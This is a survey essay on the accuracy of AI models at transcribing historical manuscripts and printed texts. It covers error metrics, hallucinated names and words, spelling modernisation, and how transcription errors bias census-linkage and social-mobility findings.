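Humphries's claim that Gemini 3 Pro performs like an expert human rests mainly on studies of typists. In a 1980s study, experienced typists averaged a CER of 0.95%, with individuals ranging from 0.4% to 1.9%, and novices averaged 3.2%. Gemini's strict score of 1.67% falls between the two averages, and Humphries compares it to that of a professional typist early in their career. Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* also cites the 1% CER that professional transcription services guarantee on legible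 text.

Those typists were copying typed pages, so they almost never had to work out what a letter was. Humphries reports that 68% of typists' errors are mechanical, such as hitting a neighbouring key, whereas a model's errors on a manuscript come from reading. The modified score of 0.69% is below the experienced typists' average, but it excludes ambiguous and illegible writing, which typed pages rarely contain.

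Humphries treats the typists' figures as a minimum, reasoning that people must make more errors with handwriting than with type. This is plausible for someone who types quickly and only once, but an editor who checks the finished text against the page will remove most typing slips and might have an error rate below 0.95% on a clear letter. Experts probably do worse on hard documents. The two specialists in medieval Arabic differed by 2.6%, and Yang's three transcribers of Lin Yutang's notebooks had error rates of 2% to 4%. None of these figures shows what a palaeographer would score on the 50 English documents.

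The transcription services' accuracy guarantee is a contract term, not a measured result. Gemini's strict character error rate (CER) would not meet it unless some differences from the expert transcription were not counted as errors.

The claim of expert performance may well be true for documents of this kind. To test it, two or more palaeographers would have to transcribe the same 50 documents independently, under the same rules as the model.

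### Chagué's objections

On the day Humphries published his results, the digital historian Dan Cohen, who had tried Gemini 3 on three letters, wrote that one of the hardest problems in digital humanities had "finally been solved". Chagué (2025), in *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job*, objects that this evidence is far too narrow for the claim. All three letters were written in English in the first half of the nineteenth century, by people whose biographies or correspondence had already been published.

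She also found mistakes in transcriptions that Cohen had called perfect. In a letter by the mathematician George Boole, the model added a word because it had not recognised that another word was split between two lines. In the second letter, it wrongly marked *transmitted* as crossed out and gave a plausible reason for the deletion. The model stopped transcribing the third letter after a few lines. The writer had turned the sheet sideways and written across the existing text, which people did to save paper until well into the twentieth century.

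Chagué thinks Cohen underrated the older software as well when he wrote that the best of it struggles to read 80% of words correctly. She transcribed the Boole pages herself and scored Transkribus against her version, and it got 88% of the words and 95% of the characters right. Her transcription was not fully independent, because she had consulted Gemini's reading while making it, but this could hardly explain why Transkribus did better than Cohen said. Humphries gives the same low figure as Cohen for Transkribus on English documents, a WER of 20% without further training.

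Chagué had not yet read Humphries's post, and some of her criticism does not apply to it. Humphries scored fifty documents against a reference, which is much better evidence than three letters judged by eye, and he reports the errors. Her point about scope still applies to the claim in his headline that Gemini has solved handwriting recognition. In the article, he limits this claim to English. When a reader of Generative History reported in 2026 that newer Gemini models still did poorly on difficult Dutch and Portuguese handwriting, Humphries answered that he was speaking only of English texts from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The same reader had found that models do well on clear French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese writing, and suspects that the difficulty of the hand matters more than the language.

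### Research assistants and printed patents

*Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (Griesshaber and Streb, 2025) compares a model with people reading the same pages, though the pages are printed. Griesshaber and Streb took one page at random from each of 41 volumes of the German patent register for 1877 to 1918. Each page lists 20 to 50 patents in two columns, and the volumes from 1894 onwards use Gothic type. Two research assistants transcribed the 41 pages, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

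Griesshaber and Streb had planned to treat the assistants' work as correct and look for the model's mistakes. They found that many of the differences between the two transcriptions were mistakes by the assistants, who had skipped some patents and swapped digits in others, for example typing 299187 for 299178. They asked the assistants to correct their work until no known errors remained, and used the corrected version as the reference. Gemini was closer to it on 27 pages, the assistants' first version was closer on 13, and one page was a tie. If both were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time.

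Griesshaber and Streb's reference transcription may have favoured Gemini. The assistants went back to their text because it differed from Gemini's, so they were most likely to find mistakes that Gemini had not made. A mistake that both had made would not show up as a difference, so it would count against neither. Griesshaber and Streb also revised their instructions to the model several times, testing them on the same 41 pages. Tuning a system on a sample inflates its score on that sample, even if the sample is random and, as they argue, represents the whole register. Keeping a second set of pages aside until the end would have avoided this.

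The assistants were told to type the historical long s, but Gemini mostly typed an ordinary s. Griesshaber and Streb didn't convert the two forms to one before scoring, so every ordinary s Gemini typed for a long s also counted as an error.

Some of the assistants' disadvantage came from inattention rather than misreading. Their version had 12 fewer patents than the corrected one, and each missing patent adds 2% to 3% to a page's CER. They took about two hours to transcribe a page and extract its data, and they needed a reading aid for the Gothic type. The result shows that a model can be more reliable than hired assistants at a long, repetitive task. It is weak evidence of how models compare with palaeographers, whose skill lies in reading difficult handwriting.

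For historians extracting data, the advantage also depended on the type of information. The researchers divided each correctly matched entry into five pieces of information. The pipeline got 99.5% of patent numbers right and the assistants 97.9%, but the assistants were more accurate on patent titles and patent holders' names, partly because of the long s.

### Medieval Arabic and twenty other languages

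El Jamiy and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper relative of Gemini 3 Pro, on their medieval Arabic manuscripts. They gave it images of single lines cropped from the pages, either with no examples or with three transcribed lines from another manuscript or chapter. Before scoring, they removed special characters, everything outside the Arabic script, and the strokes scribes used to stretch words.

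The model's CER ranged from 16.3%, on copies in the Naskh script when it had seen three examples, to 21.7%, on treatises by other authors when it had seen none. Its WER was between 54% and 64%. Even the lowest CER is six times the rate at which the two specialists disagreed. The specialists knew the text and worked from whole pages, but those advantages don't explain so large a gap. El Jamiy and colleagues did not report results for Gemini 3 Pro, and more recent models may do better.

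Removing the stretching strokes had a large effect. On one line of 11 characters, a long stroke caused the model to output 4,037 characters. That line raised the character error rate for its group of manuscripts from 18.9% to 74.3%.

Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare the widest range of languages in *CHURRO*. They combined 155 existing collections of historical documents and trained a small vision-language model, also called CHURRO, on most of the pages. The test set has 30 handwritten pages in each of 21 languages or groups of related languages. Their score measures similarity, and 100% means the two texts are identical. Like the CER in *GutenOCR*, it is calculated relative to the length of the longer text.

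| Handwriting in | Gemini 2.5 Pro | CHURRO |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| Arabic | 87.0% | 77.5% |
| English | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| German | 73.9% | 83.1% |
| Latin | 66.5% | 70.9% |
| Greek | 54.6% | 67.4% |
| Hebrew | 30.4% | 42.3% |
| Khmer | 24.6% | 25.7% |
| Japanese | 18.0% | 59.6% |
| Sanskrit | 15.8% | 21.5% |
| Average of all 21 | 63.6% | 70.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, so these figures are better for comparing languages than for judging what current software can do. The test used whole pages, so mistakes in reading order may help explain why English reaches only 80%. Even when Semnani and colleagues picked the best answer from all their systems for each English page, the similarity was only 89.7%.

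The team found faults in the reference transcriptions for 16 of the collections and reviewed corrections suggested by Gemini 2.5 Pro. If they accepted a wrong suggestion, Gemini would score higher for repeating it. In a sample of 50 pages, they also found two whose reference left out part of the text, so a system that transcribed the whole page would lose marks.

A model's score for a language can depend heavily on which manuscripts are in the test. CHURRO had a similarity of 77.5% on handwritten Arabic in its developers' test, but a CER between 59% and 120% on the scientific manuscripts tested by El Jamiy and colleagues. Two differences probably contributed to the weaker result. The pages in the developers' test came from the same collections as the training pages, so the writing was similar. CHURRO was also trained on whole pages, while El Jamiy and colleagues gave it single lines. Qari-OCR,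 a model trained specifically for Arabic, did even worse on the scientific manuscripts, with a CER of 79% to 253%.

### When a newer model scores worse

A new version of a model can read manuscripts worse than the one before it. On the 50 English documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro's strict CER was over a third higher than its predecessor's, although Humphries's settings allowed the newer model slightly more variation in its answers. He also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was significantly better than 4.6, but that 4.8 was worse than 4.7. His explanation is that the companies don't prioritize historical handwriting, so a change they make for another purpose can make a model worse at reading it.

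Google has since withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro, so nobody can repeat the test that produced the 1.67% score. An archive that chose the model because of that score has to use a different one.

Some new models did badly in the Basel test without misreading anything. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released after the joint leader Gemini 4 Argon, came last. According to RISE's release notes, all its answers on the medieval pages were empty or cut off because it had used up its output limit on thinking. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro lost eight of its 12 answers in this way and ranked far below the older Kimi K3. RISE had halved the output limit in September 2026, so a user with a higher limit might get a complete transcription from either model. In another RISE test, on hospital duty rosters, Claude Opus 5 came 87th of 93, mainly because it gave its answers in an unrequested format.

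Published scores are a poor substitute for testing a model on one's own documents. An archive can keep a few dozen carefully transcribed pages and repeat the test on them whenever the model, its settings or the prompt changes. It also needs to read the output when a score is bad, since blank output and misread text need different fixes.

### Whether the models had already seen the text

A model's score is misleading if its training data included the answers, because the model may reproduce text that it could not have read from the image. This problem, known as contamination, is especially serious for manuscripts because the best-known ones have printed editions, and companies train their models on huge quantities of text without saying exactly which. A model tested on the Tolsum tablet could produce *bovem* because so many books quote Vollgraff's mistaken reading. If the reference transcription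 also came from Vollgraff's edition, the scorer would mark the mistake as correct.

Chagué argues that a model could have had help with Boole's letter, one of Cohen's examples, even if it had never seen a full transcription, because the archive in Cork that holds the letter has put a detailed summary online, with several direct quotations. Humphries and Leddy tried to choose documents that were not in the training data, but Humphries acknowledges that they can't be sure. Models are more likely to have trained on the Basel test, because RISE has had the page images and Serif's transcription online since October 2025. Semnani and colleagues built their test from collections that other researchers had already released, so general models may have trained on some of those pages.

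El Jamiy and colleagues took the most care to avoid images that models had been trained on, preferring manuscripts that are not publicly accessible online. A model may still have been trained on the text from another copy, but their results offer a rough check on this. Most of their lines come from one chapter of al-Bīrūnī's treatise, and that chapter has a modern critical edition. Without examples, Gemini 3 Flash had a CER of 17% to 20% on that chapter and 19% on other chapters of the same work. If it had been reproducing the edition from its training data, it should have done much better on the edited chapter.

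Some evidence also suggests that contamination is not the main reason for the best Basel scores. Claude Opus 4.5 is among the 29 joint leaders, and the version RISE tested is dated 1 November 2025, only about ten days after the transcriptions went online, so it is very unlikely to have trained on them. Newer models could have, so a small improvement over Opus 4.5 on these 12 pages would be weak evidence of better reading.

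## Which kinds of machine error mislead historians

Suppose one machine transcribes the account-book entry "Paid 15 li. to Mooss" as "paid 15 li to Mooss", and another transcribes it as "Paid 51 li. to Mooss". Each gets two of the 20 characters wrong, so both have a CER of 10%. The small p and missing full stop don't matter to a historian of trade, but 51 pounds is more than three times the true sum. Yet the output with the right sum has the worse WER, 40% compared with 20%, because it has two wrong words ("paid" and "li") and the other has only one ("51").

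Ignoring capitals and punctuation helps here. The harmless output then has a CER of 0% and the harmful one 10.5%. But edit distance treats all errors the same, as *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) points out, so even with this change a wrong digit counts no more than a wrong vowel. Ignoring punctuation can also hide a wrong number, because 1.5 and 15 become identical.

An error does more harm if nobody notices it. A reader who saw "Paid l§ li." would go back to the image, but a payment wrongly transcribed as 51 pounds could go unchecked because the amount is believable.

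### Nonsense and plausible words

How easy an error is to spot depends partly on the software. When the ink is unclear, a specialised recogniser often produces a string that is not a word, which a proofreader or spelling checker can find. A vision-language model has had wider training in language, so it is more likely to write a real word that fits the sentence.

Vesalainen and colleagues give examples of both from their test on about 10,000 lines of printed English.

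| Printed text | Output | System |
|---|---|---|
| rigorously enforced | merely enforced | Qwen |
| Groans of the Britains | Gentleman of the Britains | Qwen |
| tarded not the execution | seemed not the execution | Qwen |
| summoned under the | summened under the | TrOCR |
| lords of, see Lords | jects of, see hards | TrOCR |

"Merely enforced" is good English but nearly reverses the meaning. A specialist might notice that "Gentleman" should be "Groans", because the Groans of the Britons was a fifth-century appeal to Rome for help, but a search for "Groans" would miss the line. The word "tarded" is probably the end of "retarded", which the printer had split between two lines. Qwen was given one line at a time and replaced the half-word with a whole one.

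TrOCR also made errors that consist of real words, such as "his incapable to fulfil" for "his inequality to fulfil the conjugal duties". Vesalainen and colleagues checked both systems' wrong words against a list of eighteenth-century vocabulary and found many real words from each, with no clear difference between the totals. The evidence that Qwen's substitutions fit the context better comes from reading examples. A misreading by TrOCR also tended to cause errors in the words after it, while Qwen's errors usually did not spread.

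Both systems did much worse on short lines, which offer little context. Qwen's WER was 9.2% on short lines and 2.3% on long ones, and TrOCR's was 15.3% and 3.6%. Lists, indexes and accounts consist largely of short lines, so an average over a whole book probably understates the error rate in the parts that historians use for data.

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found a clearer difference between the two kinds of software. They tested five vision-language models and two specialised recognisers, Kraken and Tesseract, on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. In Greek, 27% of the words the vision-language models misread came out as other real words, compared with 17% for Kraken and 21% for Tesseract. In Arabic, the shares were 45%, 22% and 34%. The Arabic ranking stayed the same on 946 words that every system misread, so it was not simply due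 to some systems failing on harder words.

Multiplying each system's share by its number of misread words gives a rough count of the errors that a spelling checker would miss. These are the figures for Greek, on pages with about 17,000 words:

| System | Type | Median CER | Misread words | Misread as another real word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | Specialised | 4.1% | 222 | 38 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | Vision-language | 4.1% | 393 | 64 |
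| Qwen3-VL-8B | Vision-language | 5.1% | 917 | 295 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Vision-language | 6.4% | 1,135 | 365 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | Vision-language | 6.7% | 901 | 218 |
| Tesseract | Specialised | 7.5% | 706 | 150 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language | 8.0% | 1,280 | 316 |

Qwen3-VL-8B has a lower CER than Tesseract but almost twice as many real-word errors. If an editor automatically fixed every non-word, Qwen's text would therefore still have more real-word errors than Tesseract's. Not all vision-language models have this problem, since LightOnOCR makes fewer than half as many real-word errors as Tesseract. Kraken, which had trained on similar editions, did best in both languages.

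Karamolegkou and colleagues also tested whether the models were guessing. They typeset pages of Greek and Arabic with the letters scrambled, so that the correct transcription was nonsense. A system that only matched shapes should copy nonsense almost as well as sense. Fully scrambling the letters raised the vision-language models' CER by 13 to 42 percentage points in Greek, and the specialised recognisers' by 3 to 6. Shuffling whole words had little effect on either kind of system. The vision-language models therefore seem to rely more on familiar words than on sentence context. Karamolegkou and colleagues note that unfamiliar strings of letters may simply be harder for these models to read, which would also explain the result.

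A fluent wrong word may be a misreading rather than a guess. For three of the models, the researchers calculated how much the image had raised the probability of each piece of output. When olmOCR substituted a wrong Greek word, the image had contributed less than it did to small slips such as a wrong accent, as one would expect if the model were filling in the word from learned patterns of Greek. For Qwen3-VL-8B the image had contributed more, so that model was apparently misreading the word.

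### Spellings made newer or older

A modernisation error silently replaces an unusual form in the original with a more common one. In the test by Vesalainen and colleagues, Qwen changed "Antient history" to "Ancient history" and "imploy" to "employ". TrOCR's changes were mostly limited to splitting joined letters, as in "Caesar" for "Cæsar".

In Generative History, Humphries reports that 61% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors on the 50 English documents replaced what was on the page with something statistically more likely, by standardising capitals, punctuation or spelling. He adds that the model avoided such replacements 99% of the time, so it kept most of the old spellings. Names and numbers made up 6% of the errors, and the rest were mainly questions of format, such as how to represent an insertion in typed text.

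Humphries attributes the errors in names and numbers to the difficulty of predicting them. Context doesn't show whether a writer meant 1765 or 1766, unless the document is a journal whose dates run in order. The 6% is the share of errors that involve names and numbers, not the rate at which the model misreads them. If the percentages refer to wrong words, the strict WER of 4.42% means about 440 wrong words in 10,000, of which about 27 are names or numbers, or roughly one for every two documents. Humphries does not say how many names and numbers the documents contain. If they make up less than 6% of the words, the model misreads them more often than other words.

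Modernisation is usually inconsistent, which makes it hard for historians to allow for. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on typewritten Spanish documents from Uruguay. One version of Qwen corrected the typist's *avejas* but kept *permamentes*, a misspelling of *permanentes* ("permanent"). Anyone using such a transcription to study the typists' spelling would see a mixture of their errors and the model's corrections.

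Models can also make a text look older than it is. In *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, Levchenko (2025) gave 12 models 1,029 pages from Russian books printed between 1752 and 1801. The books use the Civil font, which Peter the Great had introduced early in the century and which left out several medieval letters. Many of the models inserted letters that printers had already abandoned, although Levchenko had expected them to modernise the spelling. GPT-4o did this in 59% of its files, while Claude 3.7 and Qwen 2.5 inserted very few. The insertions followed a pattern, with the old letter omega, for instance, appearing in prepositions and prefixes.

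The CER does not show whether a model has modernised a spelling or made it more archaic, so Levchenko proposes two more measures. The Historical Character Preservation Rate measures how well a model keeps the letters that belong to the period, and the Archaic Insertion Rate measures how often it adds letters that had already gone out of use. A model that modernised everything would do well on insertions and badly on preservation, so a historian needs both measures.

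| Model | CER | Error rate on period letters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 6.1% | 32.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 7.3% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 20.7% |

Gemini 2.0 has a lower CER than Claude 3.7 but gets twice as many of the period letters wrong, so CER alone is a poor basis for choosing a model to study Russian spelling. All these models are now old, and we can infer little about current models from their error rates, but the measures still apply.

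Levchenko suggests that the models had seen Russian texts from many periods without dates attached, and so treated any archaic letter as a sign of old writing in general. The basic prompt may have contributed, because it asked for "the original Old Russian orthography", and Old Russian is also a name for the medieval language. A longer prompt in Russian, with an explanation that the books did not use the Church Slavonic letters, lowered the CER of several models by up to two percentage points. Levchenko does not report the insertions separately for each prompt, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the wording.

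These spelling changes matter a great deal to a historian who dates a text by its spelling, because modernised forms suggest a later date and archaic forms an earlier one. They make no difference to a historian who wants to know what a book says about grain prices.

### Invented text

Researchers call text that a model has made up a hallucination, but they define the term differently. Gardella and colleagues count text that is plausible as language but has no visible basis in the image or contradicts it. Under this definition, reading a damaged *e* as a *c* is an ordinary error, while writing a plausible word where the page has none is a hallucination.

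Gardella and colleagues tested models on documents from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985, which investigators of human rights abuses use as evidence. On 175 pages, the best model had a median character error rate of 1.72%. Yet the models sometimes replaced a person's name with somebody else's, or one country with another, usually where the typing was perfectly legible. They also added names to lists. Where one page had a patch with no recoverable text, most of the models wrote plausible words, although the prompt had told them to mark unreadable text. Gardella and colleagues describe these errors but don't count them, so their study doesn't show how often they happen.

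Semnani and colleagues inspected 50 outputs from Qwen 2.5 VL, a small general model, and found major hallucinations in 36%. These occurred when the model could not read the page and wrote something that suited the type of document. For an eighteenth-century Dutch letter, its output included "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter"). CHURRO, the same model after further training on historical documents, had no hallucinations in its 50 outputs. The training therefore greatly reduced hallucinations, although a true rate of up to about 6% would be consistent with finding none in 50 outputs.

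Stronger models can still make errors that mislead historians. HKUST Library's *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* describes a test on five legible clippings from Chinese newspapers of 1945. One article was about the re-education of Japanese prisoners. GPT-5 read the headline but failed to follow the columns, and produced a ten-point list of policies that was not in the article. Gemini 3 changed a phrase about performing plays on "Japanese bandit atrocities" to one about performing "daily meaningful plays". HKUST Library attributes this to safety training that steers the model away from violent language. A simpler explanation is that the model confused two similar characters, 寇 ("bandit") and 常 (part of the word for "daily"), and completed the phrase to match, but five clippings are too few to show which explanation is right.

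Humphries, by contrast, reports in Generative History that Gemini 3 Pro's transcriptions of the English documents contained no hallucinations, which he defines as insertions or replacements "not derived from the text". His definition is close to Gardella and colleagues'. He did find 20 cases in about 10,000 words where the model confused short words such as *in* and *on* or *these* and *those*, but he classed them as spelling errors. Gardella and colleagues would probably not have called them hallucinations either, since the words look alike.

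The definitions therefore explain little of the difference between the studies. Much of it probably comes from how well each model could read its documents. Humphries gave a leading model the kind of English writing it reads best, while Semnani and colleagues gave a small model pages in many languages, some of which it could hardly read. Layout matters too. The Chinese clippings were legible, but their columns wrapped around pictures and headlines. One reader of Generative History replied that Gemini had substituted words in their own documents, so the absence of invented text in Humphries's set doesn't extend to every English manuscript.

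Some invented text is obvious. A vision-language model can get stuck repeating itself, and the only fixed limit on the length of its output is the one its user sets. Kraken and Tesseract produce at most one character for each narrow slice of the line, so their output can't grow far beyond the writing. Karamolegkou and colleagues found no repetition loops in either, but found some in Arabic for all five vision-language models. LightOnOCR repeated itself in only 49 of about 3,200 lines, but those lines had an average CER of 6,894%. Including them raised its mean CER from 234% to 335%, while its median over all lines was 15%.

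Gemini 3 Flash produced 4,037 characters for an 11-character line of Arabic, presumably mostly by repeating one character, the sign for a stretched pen stroke. This was by far the largest error by edit distance that El Jamiy and colleagues reported, but it was probably one of the least misleading, because no reader would take the output for a transcription and a program can flag any output much longer than its line could hold.

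### Ranking errors by their consequences

Whether an error changes a fact that a historian would use, and whether a reader of the transcription would notice it, are better measures of harm than the number of wrong characters. The table uses these two criteria to rank the errors described so far, from most to least harmful.

| Error | Example | Does it change a fact? | Would a reader notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
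| Wrong name, number or date | *51* for *15* | Yes | Rarely, unless other evidence contradicts it |
| Invented entry or passage | An extra name in a list | Yes | Rarely, without the image |
| Plausible wrong word | *merely* for *rigorously* | Often | Rarely |
| Changed spelling | *Ancient* for *Antient* | Only for studies of language, scribes or dating | Rarely |
| Nonsense in a name | *Bisittiner* for *Birgittiner* | It hides the fact | Usually |
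| Runaway repetition | 4,037 characters for 11 | It hides the rest of the line | Almost always |
| Nonsense in an ordinary word | *summened* for *summoned* | Rarely | Usually |
| Capitals and punctuation | *paid* for *Paid* | Rarely | Rarely |

None of these studies measured how often readers catch each kind of error, so the last column is a judgement, and it assumes the reader has only the text. Omissions also belong near the top, since a missing line leaves nothing in the text that looks wrong.

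How much an error matters depends on the document and the research. If an account book gives a total at the foot of the page, 51 in place of 15 will stop the column from adding up. The same error in a letter would probably go unnoticed. For Levchenko's purposes, a changed spelling is among the worst errors, and a wrong page number hardly matters. Errors in names are hard to spot because a misreading can easily produce another name. Semnani and colleagues show a page on which a model turned *Birgittiner*, the name of a religious order, into the meaningless *Bisittiner*, but turned *Suso* into *Süss*, which is a real German surname.

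Correcting a transcription can turn an error into a more misleading kind, higher in the table. A language model asked to correct *summened* without seeing the page may restore *summoned* or choose another word that fits. Levchenko found that correction without the image consistently made the transcriptions worse. In the test by Karamolegkou and colleagues, it significantly improved the output of four of the seven systems in Greek and worsened that of six of the seven in Arabic. Even when the CER falls, the remaining errors may be harder to find because they no longer look like nonsense.

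Separate error rates for each kind of information let readers look at the rate that matters to their own work. Turning the ranking into a single score would instead require a weight for each kind of error, such as ten for a wrong sum, one for a wrong ordinary word and zero for a wrong capital. These weights would be arbitrary, and a historian of prices would need different ones from a historian of spelling.

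### Scoring names, sums and negations separately

*Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription* (2026) does this for the Uruguayan documents. Someone first marks the entities in the reference, meaning names, places, dates and identifiers such as document numbers. The scorer aligns the whole output with the whole reference as usual, but then counts only the errors that fall on the marked characters:

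$$\mathrm{Entity\ CER} = \frac{S_E + D_E + I_E}{N_E}$$

This is the ordinary CER with every count restricted to entities. The counts are totals across all the documents, since some pages contain many more entities than others. If the marked entities in the account-book entry are the digits of the sum and the payee's name, seven characters in all, then "paid 15 li to Mooss" has an entity CER of 0% and "Paid 51 li. to Mooss" has an entity CER of 29%, although their ordinary CERs are equal.

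The entity CER was consistently higher than the ordinary CER in this study. The systems generally read dates and places more accurately than people's names and identifiers. This fits Humphries's explanation, because dates take a limited number of forms and a model may have learned a country's place names, but a surname or file number could be almost anything. An ordinary CER is therefore likely to overstate how reliable a transcription is for a historian who wants to know who was involved.

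An entity CER can miss invented names. If a model adds a person to a list, the added name matches nothing marked in the reference, so the error may not count against any entity. A scorer should also mark the names in the output and report how many have no counterpart on the page. *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026), a test covering 29 languages, takes a related approach. According to Gardella and colleagues, it reports hallucinations as a separate category alongside the CER and WER.

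For sums, even a separate character score is a poor guide. Reading 15 as 16 or as 95 is a one-digit error in both cases, but the first is wrong by one pound and the second by eighty. The share of sums that are exactly right and the size of the errors are more useful measures. Griesshaber and Streb scored German patent numbers by the share that were right. El Jamiy and colleagues transcribed 2,618 digits in their Arabic manuscripts in a form that could be scored separately, but they don't report a separate score.

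None of these studies scores negations separately, though a negation can matter as much as a sum. If a model transcribes "The tenant has not paid" as "The tenant has now paid", the CER is 4% and the meaning is reversed. A project could mark every *not*, *no* and *never* in the reference, then check whether the output omits any or adds others.

Measuring accuracy on rare items takes a lot of text. If a test set contains 30 negations, a model that misreads almost one in ten negations would still get all 30 right about 5% of the time. A few dozen pages may be enough to estimate a CER but far too few to show that a model transcribes negations reliably.

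## How transcription errors change historical findings

Most historians use a transcription to find or date a document, count something or trace a person, and don't need every letter to be correct. Researchers have used two methods to measure how errors affect this work. Some compare parts of a source that were easier to read with parts that were harder, and others add known numbers of errors to a correct text.

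### Following people between censuses

Economic historians find the same person in two censuses to learn how Americans moved, married and changed jobs. The records contain no identifying numbers, so a linking program typically looks for someone with the same name and birthplace and about the expected age. If a transcriber misread a man's name, the program may miss him or link him to somebody else.

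Two genealogy organisations, Ancestry.com and FamilySearch, produced independent transcriptions of the 1940 US census. Ghosh, Hwang and Squires (2022), in *Links and legibility*, matched 93.1% of its 132 million records and compared the names, ignoring capitalisation, spaces and special characters. The first name or surname differed in 28% of the matched records. Bailey, Cole and colleagues (2020), in *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?*, had found differences in 25% of surnames.

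These figures are compatible with a low CER. The men in Ghosh and colleagues' city sample had names of about 13 letters. If each differing pair of names differed by only one letter, the two transcriptions would disagree on about 2.2% of letters. That is the minimum, and it is close to the 2.6% disagreement between the two specialists in medieval Arabic. A disagreement rate this low can therefore affect more than a quarter of the names.

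The two transcriptions agreed on fewer than half of the names in the worst tenth of census districts and on almost 90% in the best tenth. Each district normally had a single census taker, so Ghosh and colleagues used the rate of agreement to measure the legibility of that person's handwriting.

### Opposite sides of a street

Comparing legible districts with illegible ones would not isolate the effect of handwriting. Transcribers may disagree more in a district with many unusual foreign names, for instance, and its residents may be harder to link for other reasons. But the boundary between two districts often ran along a street, so one census taker recorded the households on one side and a different one recorded their neighbours opposite. South Highland Avenue in Los Angeles was such a street. Ghosh and colleagues used these streets as a natural experiment:

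1. They took 43 cities with digitised district maps and found 13,838 usable boundaries. They left out any that were also ward or township boundaries, because people might have had a reason to prefer one side.
2. They selected the Black and White men aged eight or over who lived along these boundaries, about 740,000 in all.
3. They checked that the two sides were alike. On the less legible side, 41.1% lived in a home their household owned and the average income from work was $892. On the more legible side, the figures were 41.2% and $890.
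4. They ran eight linking methods on the 1930 and 1940 censuses and compared the results across each boundary.

The share of men linked was 16% to 41% higher in a district with 88% agreement than in one with 53%, depending on the method. The share of links that failed a check on the parents' birthplaces was 12% to 23% lower. That check is only a rough guide to whether a link is false. In an earlier sample that genealogists had verified, 82% of the links that failed the check were true, compared with 91% of those that passed.

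Bad handwriting most affected methods that require identical names. One such method linked more men than a version that accepted similar spellings when the transcriptions agreed on more than 57% of names, but fewer when agreement was below that level. The best linking method may therefore depend on transcription quality.

The published version, Ghosh, Hwang and Squires (2024), estimates that perfect legibility would raise the share of men linked by 5 to 10 percentage points. In the manuscript version, the share would rise from 30% to 39% for a method that requires identical names, and from 53% to 61% for the most successful method, which also uses information about other household members. Better linking software therefore does not fully make up for poor transcription.

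The design compares similar people but does not account for differences between census takers. A census taker with poor handwriting may also have misheard names or guessed ages, so some of the measured effect may come from careless recording, which perfect transcription would not correct.

Hwang and Squires (2024), in *Linked samples and measurement error in historical US census data*, estimated how much of the error in census data came from transcription. They compared census records from 1850 to 1930 with genealogical profiles and found that about half of the records had a wrong name or age. Fixing every transcription error would lower the error rate for names by 41%. The remaining errors were made during the census taker's visit, so even software that read every letter correctly would reproduce them. When Hwang and Squires corrected all the names and ages, programs that link records of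 the same person found 20% to 36% more links and made fewer false ones.

### Errors that follow social position

Hwang and Squires also found that people with more education and skills had fewer errors in their records. Uneven errors like these can distort findings more than a high error rate. Suppose 30% of a town's clerks and 25% of its labourers leave between two censuses, and a historian counts everyone missing from the second census as having left. Misread names also hide some people who stayed. If this happens more often to labourers than to clerks, the historian could wrongly conclude that labourers were more likely to leave.

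| People who stayed but whom the program misses | Clerks who seem to have left | Labourers who seem to have left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 25% |
| 10% of both groups | 37% | 32.5% |
| 5% of clerks, 20% of labourers | 33.5% | 40% |

Errors that affect both groups equally make both percentages too high, but clerks still appear to leave more often. If errors are more common among labourers, the historian reaches the opposite conclusion. A larger census would not remove this bias and would only make the result look more certain.

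Better transcription alone might not make linked samples more representative. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, Black men's share of the linked samples was 45% to 78% of their share of the population. More legible handwriting raised linkage rates by more percentage points for educated men and white-collar workers, and by fewer for Black men and immigrants. Ghosh and colleagues do not know why. Perhaps records of poorer people more often contain other errors, such as wrong ages, that prevent a link even when the name is right.

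Errors can also distort counts of rare categories more than common ones. *Lessons learned developing and using a machine learning model* (2021) describes software that read 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes from Norway's 1950 census with 97% accuracy. Its counts were right for all but the smallest occupations. For example, if a town of 100,000 has 100 clockmakers and the software misreads one in every thousand other codes as "clockmaker", the number of clockmakers roughly doubles.

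Some misreadings affect many records at once. A US directory of physicians lists doctors under the name of their town, so one misread heading puts every doctor below it in the wrong place. A historian mapping doctors could then find a cluster in one town and none in the next. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (Dahl, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of extracting data from the directory's 1912 and 1921 editions, and the methods differed most over counties and, for 1921, cities. The directory is printed, but a misread heading would cause the same problem in a handwritten register.

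This does not mean that machine transcription usually changes the result. Dahl and colleagues cite work by Bäcker-Peral and others in which machine and human transcriptions of historical county tables led to statistical estimates with the same sign and significance. Those tables had a regular layout, which reduced the risk of attaching a figure to the wrong place.

### How false links make a society look more mobile

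Transcription errors can bias a result even when they are equally common in everyone's records. Historians often measure social mobility by ranking fathers and sons by occupational status and calculating the slope of sons' ranks against fathers' ranks. With a slope of 0.4, if one father ranks 10 places above another, his son will rank 4 places above the other's son on average. A lower slope means more mobility.

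A false link pairs a father with a stranger. If the strangers' occupations are unrelated to the fathers', and a share *f* of the links is false, then

$$\text{measured slope} \approx (1-f)\times\text{true slope}$$

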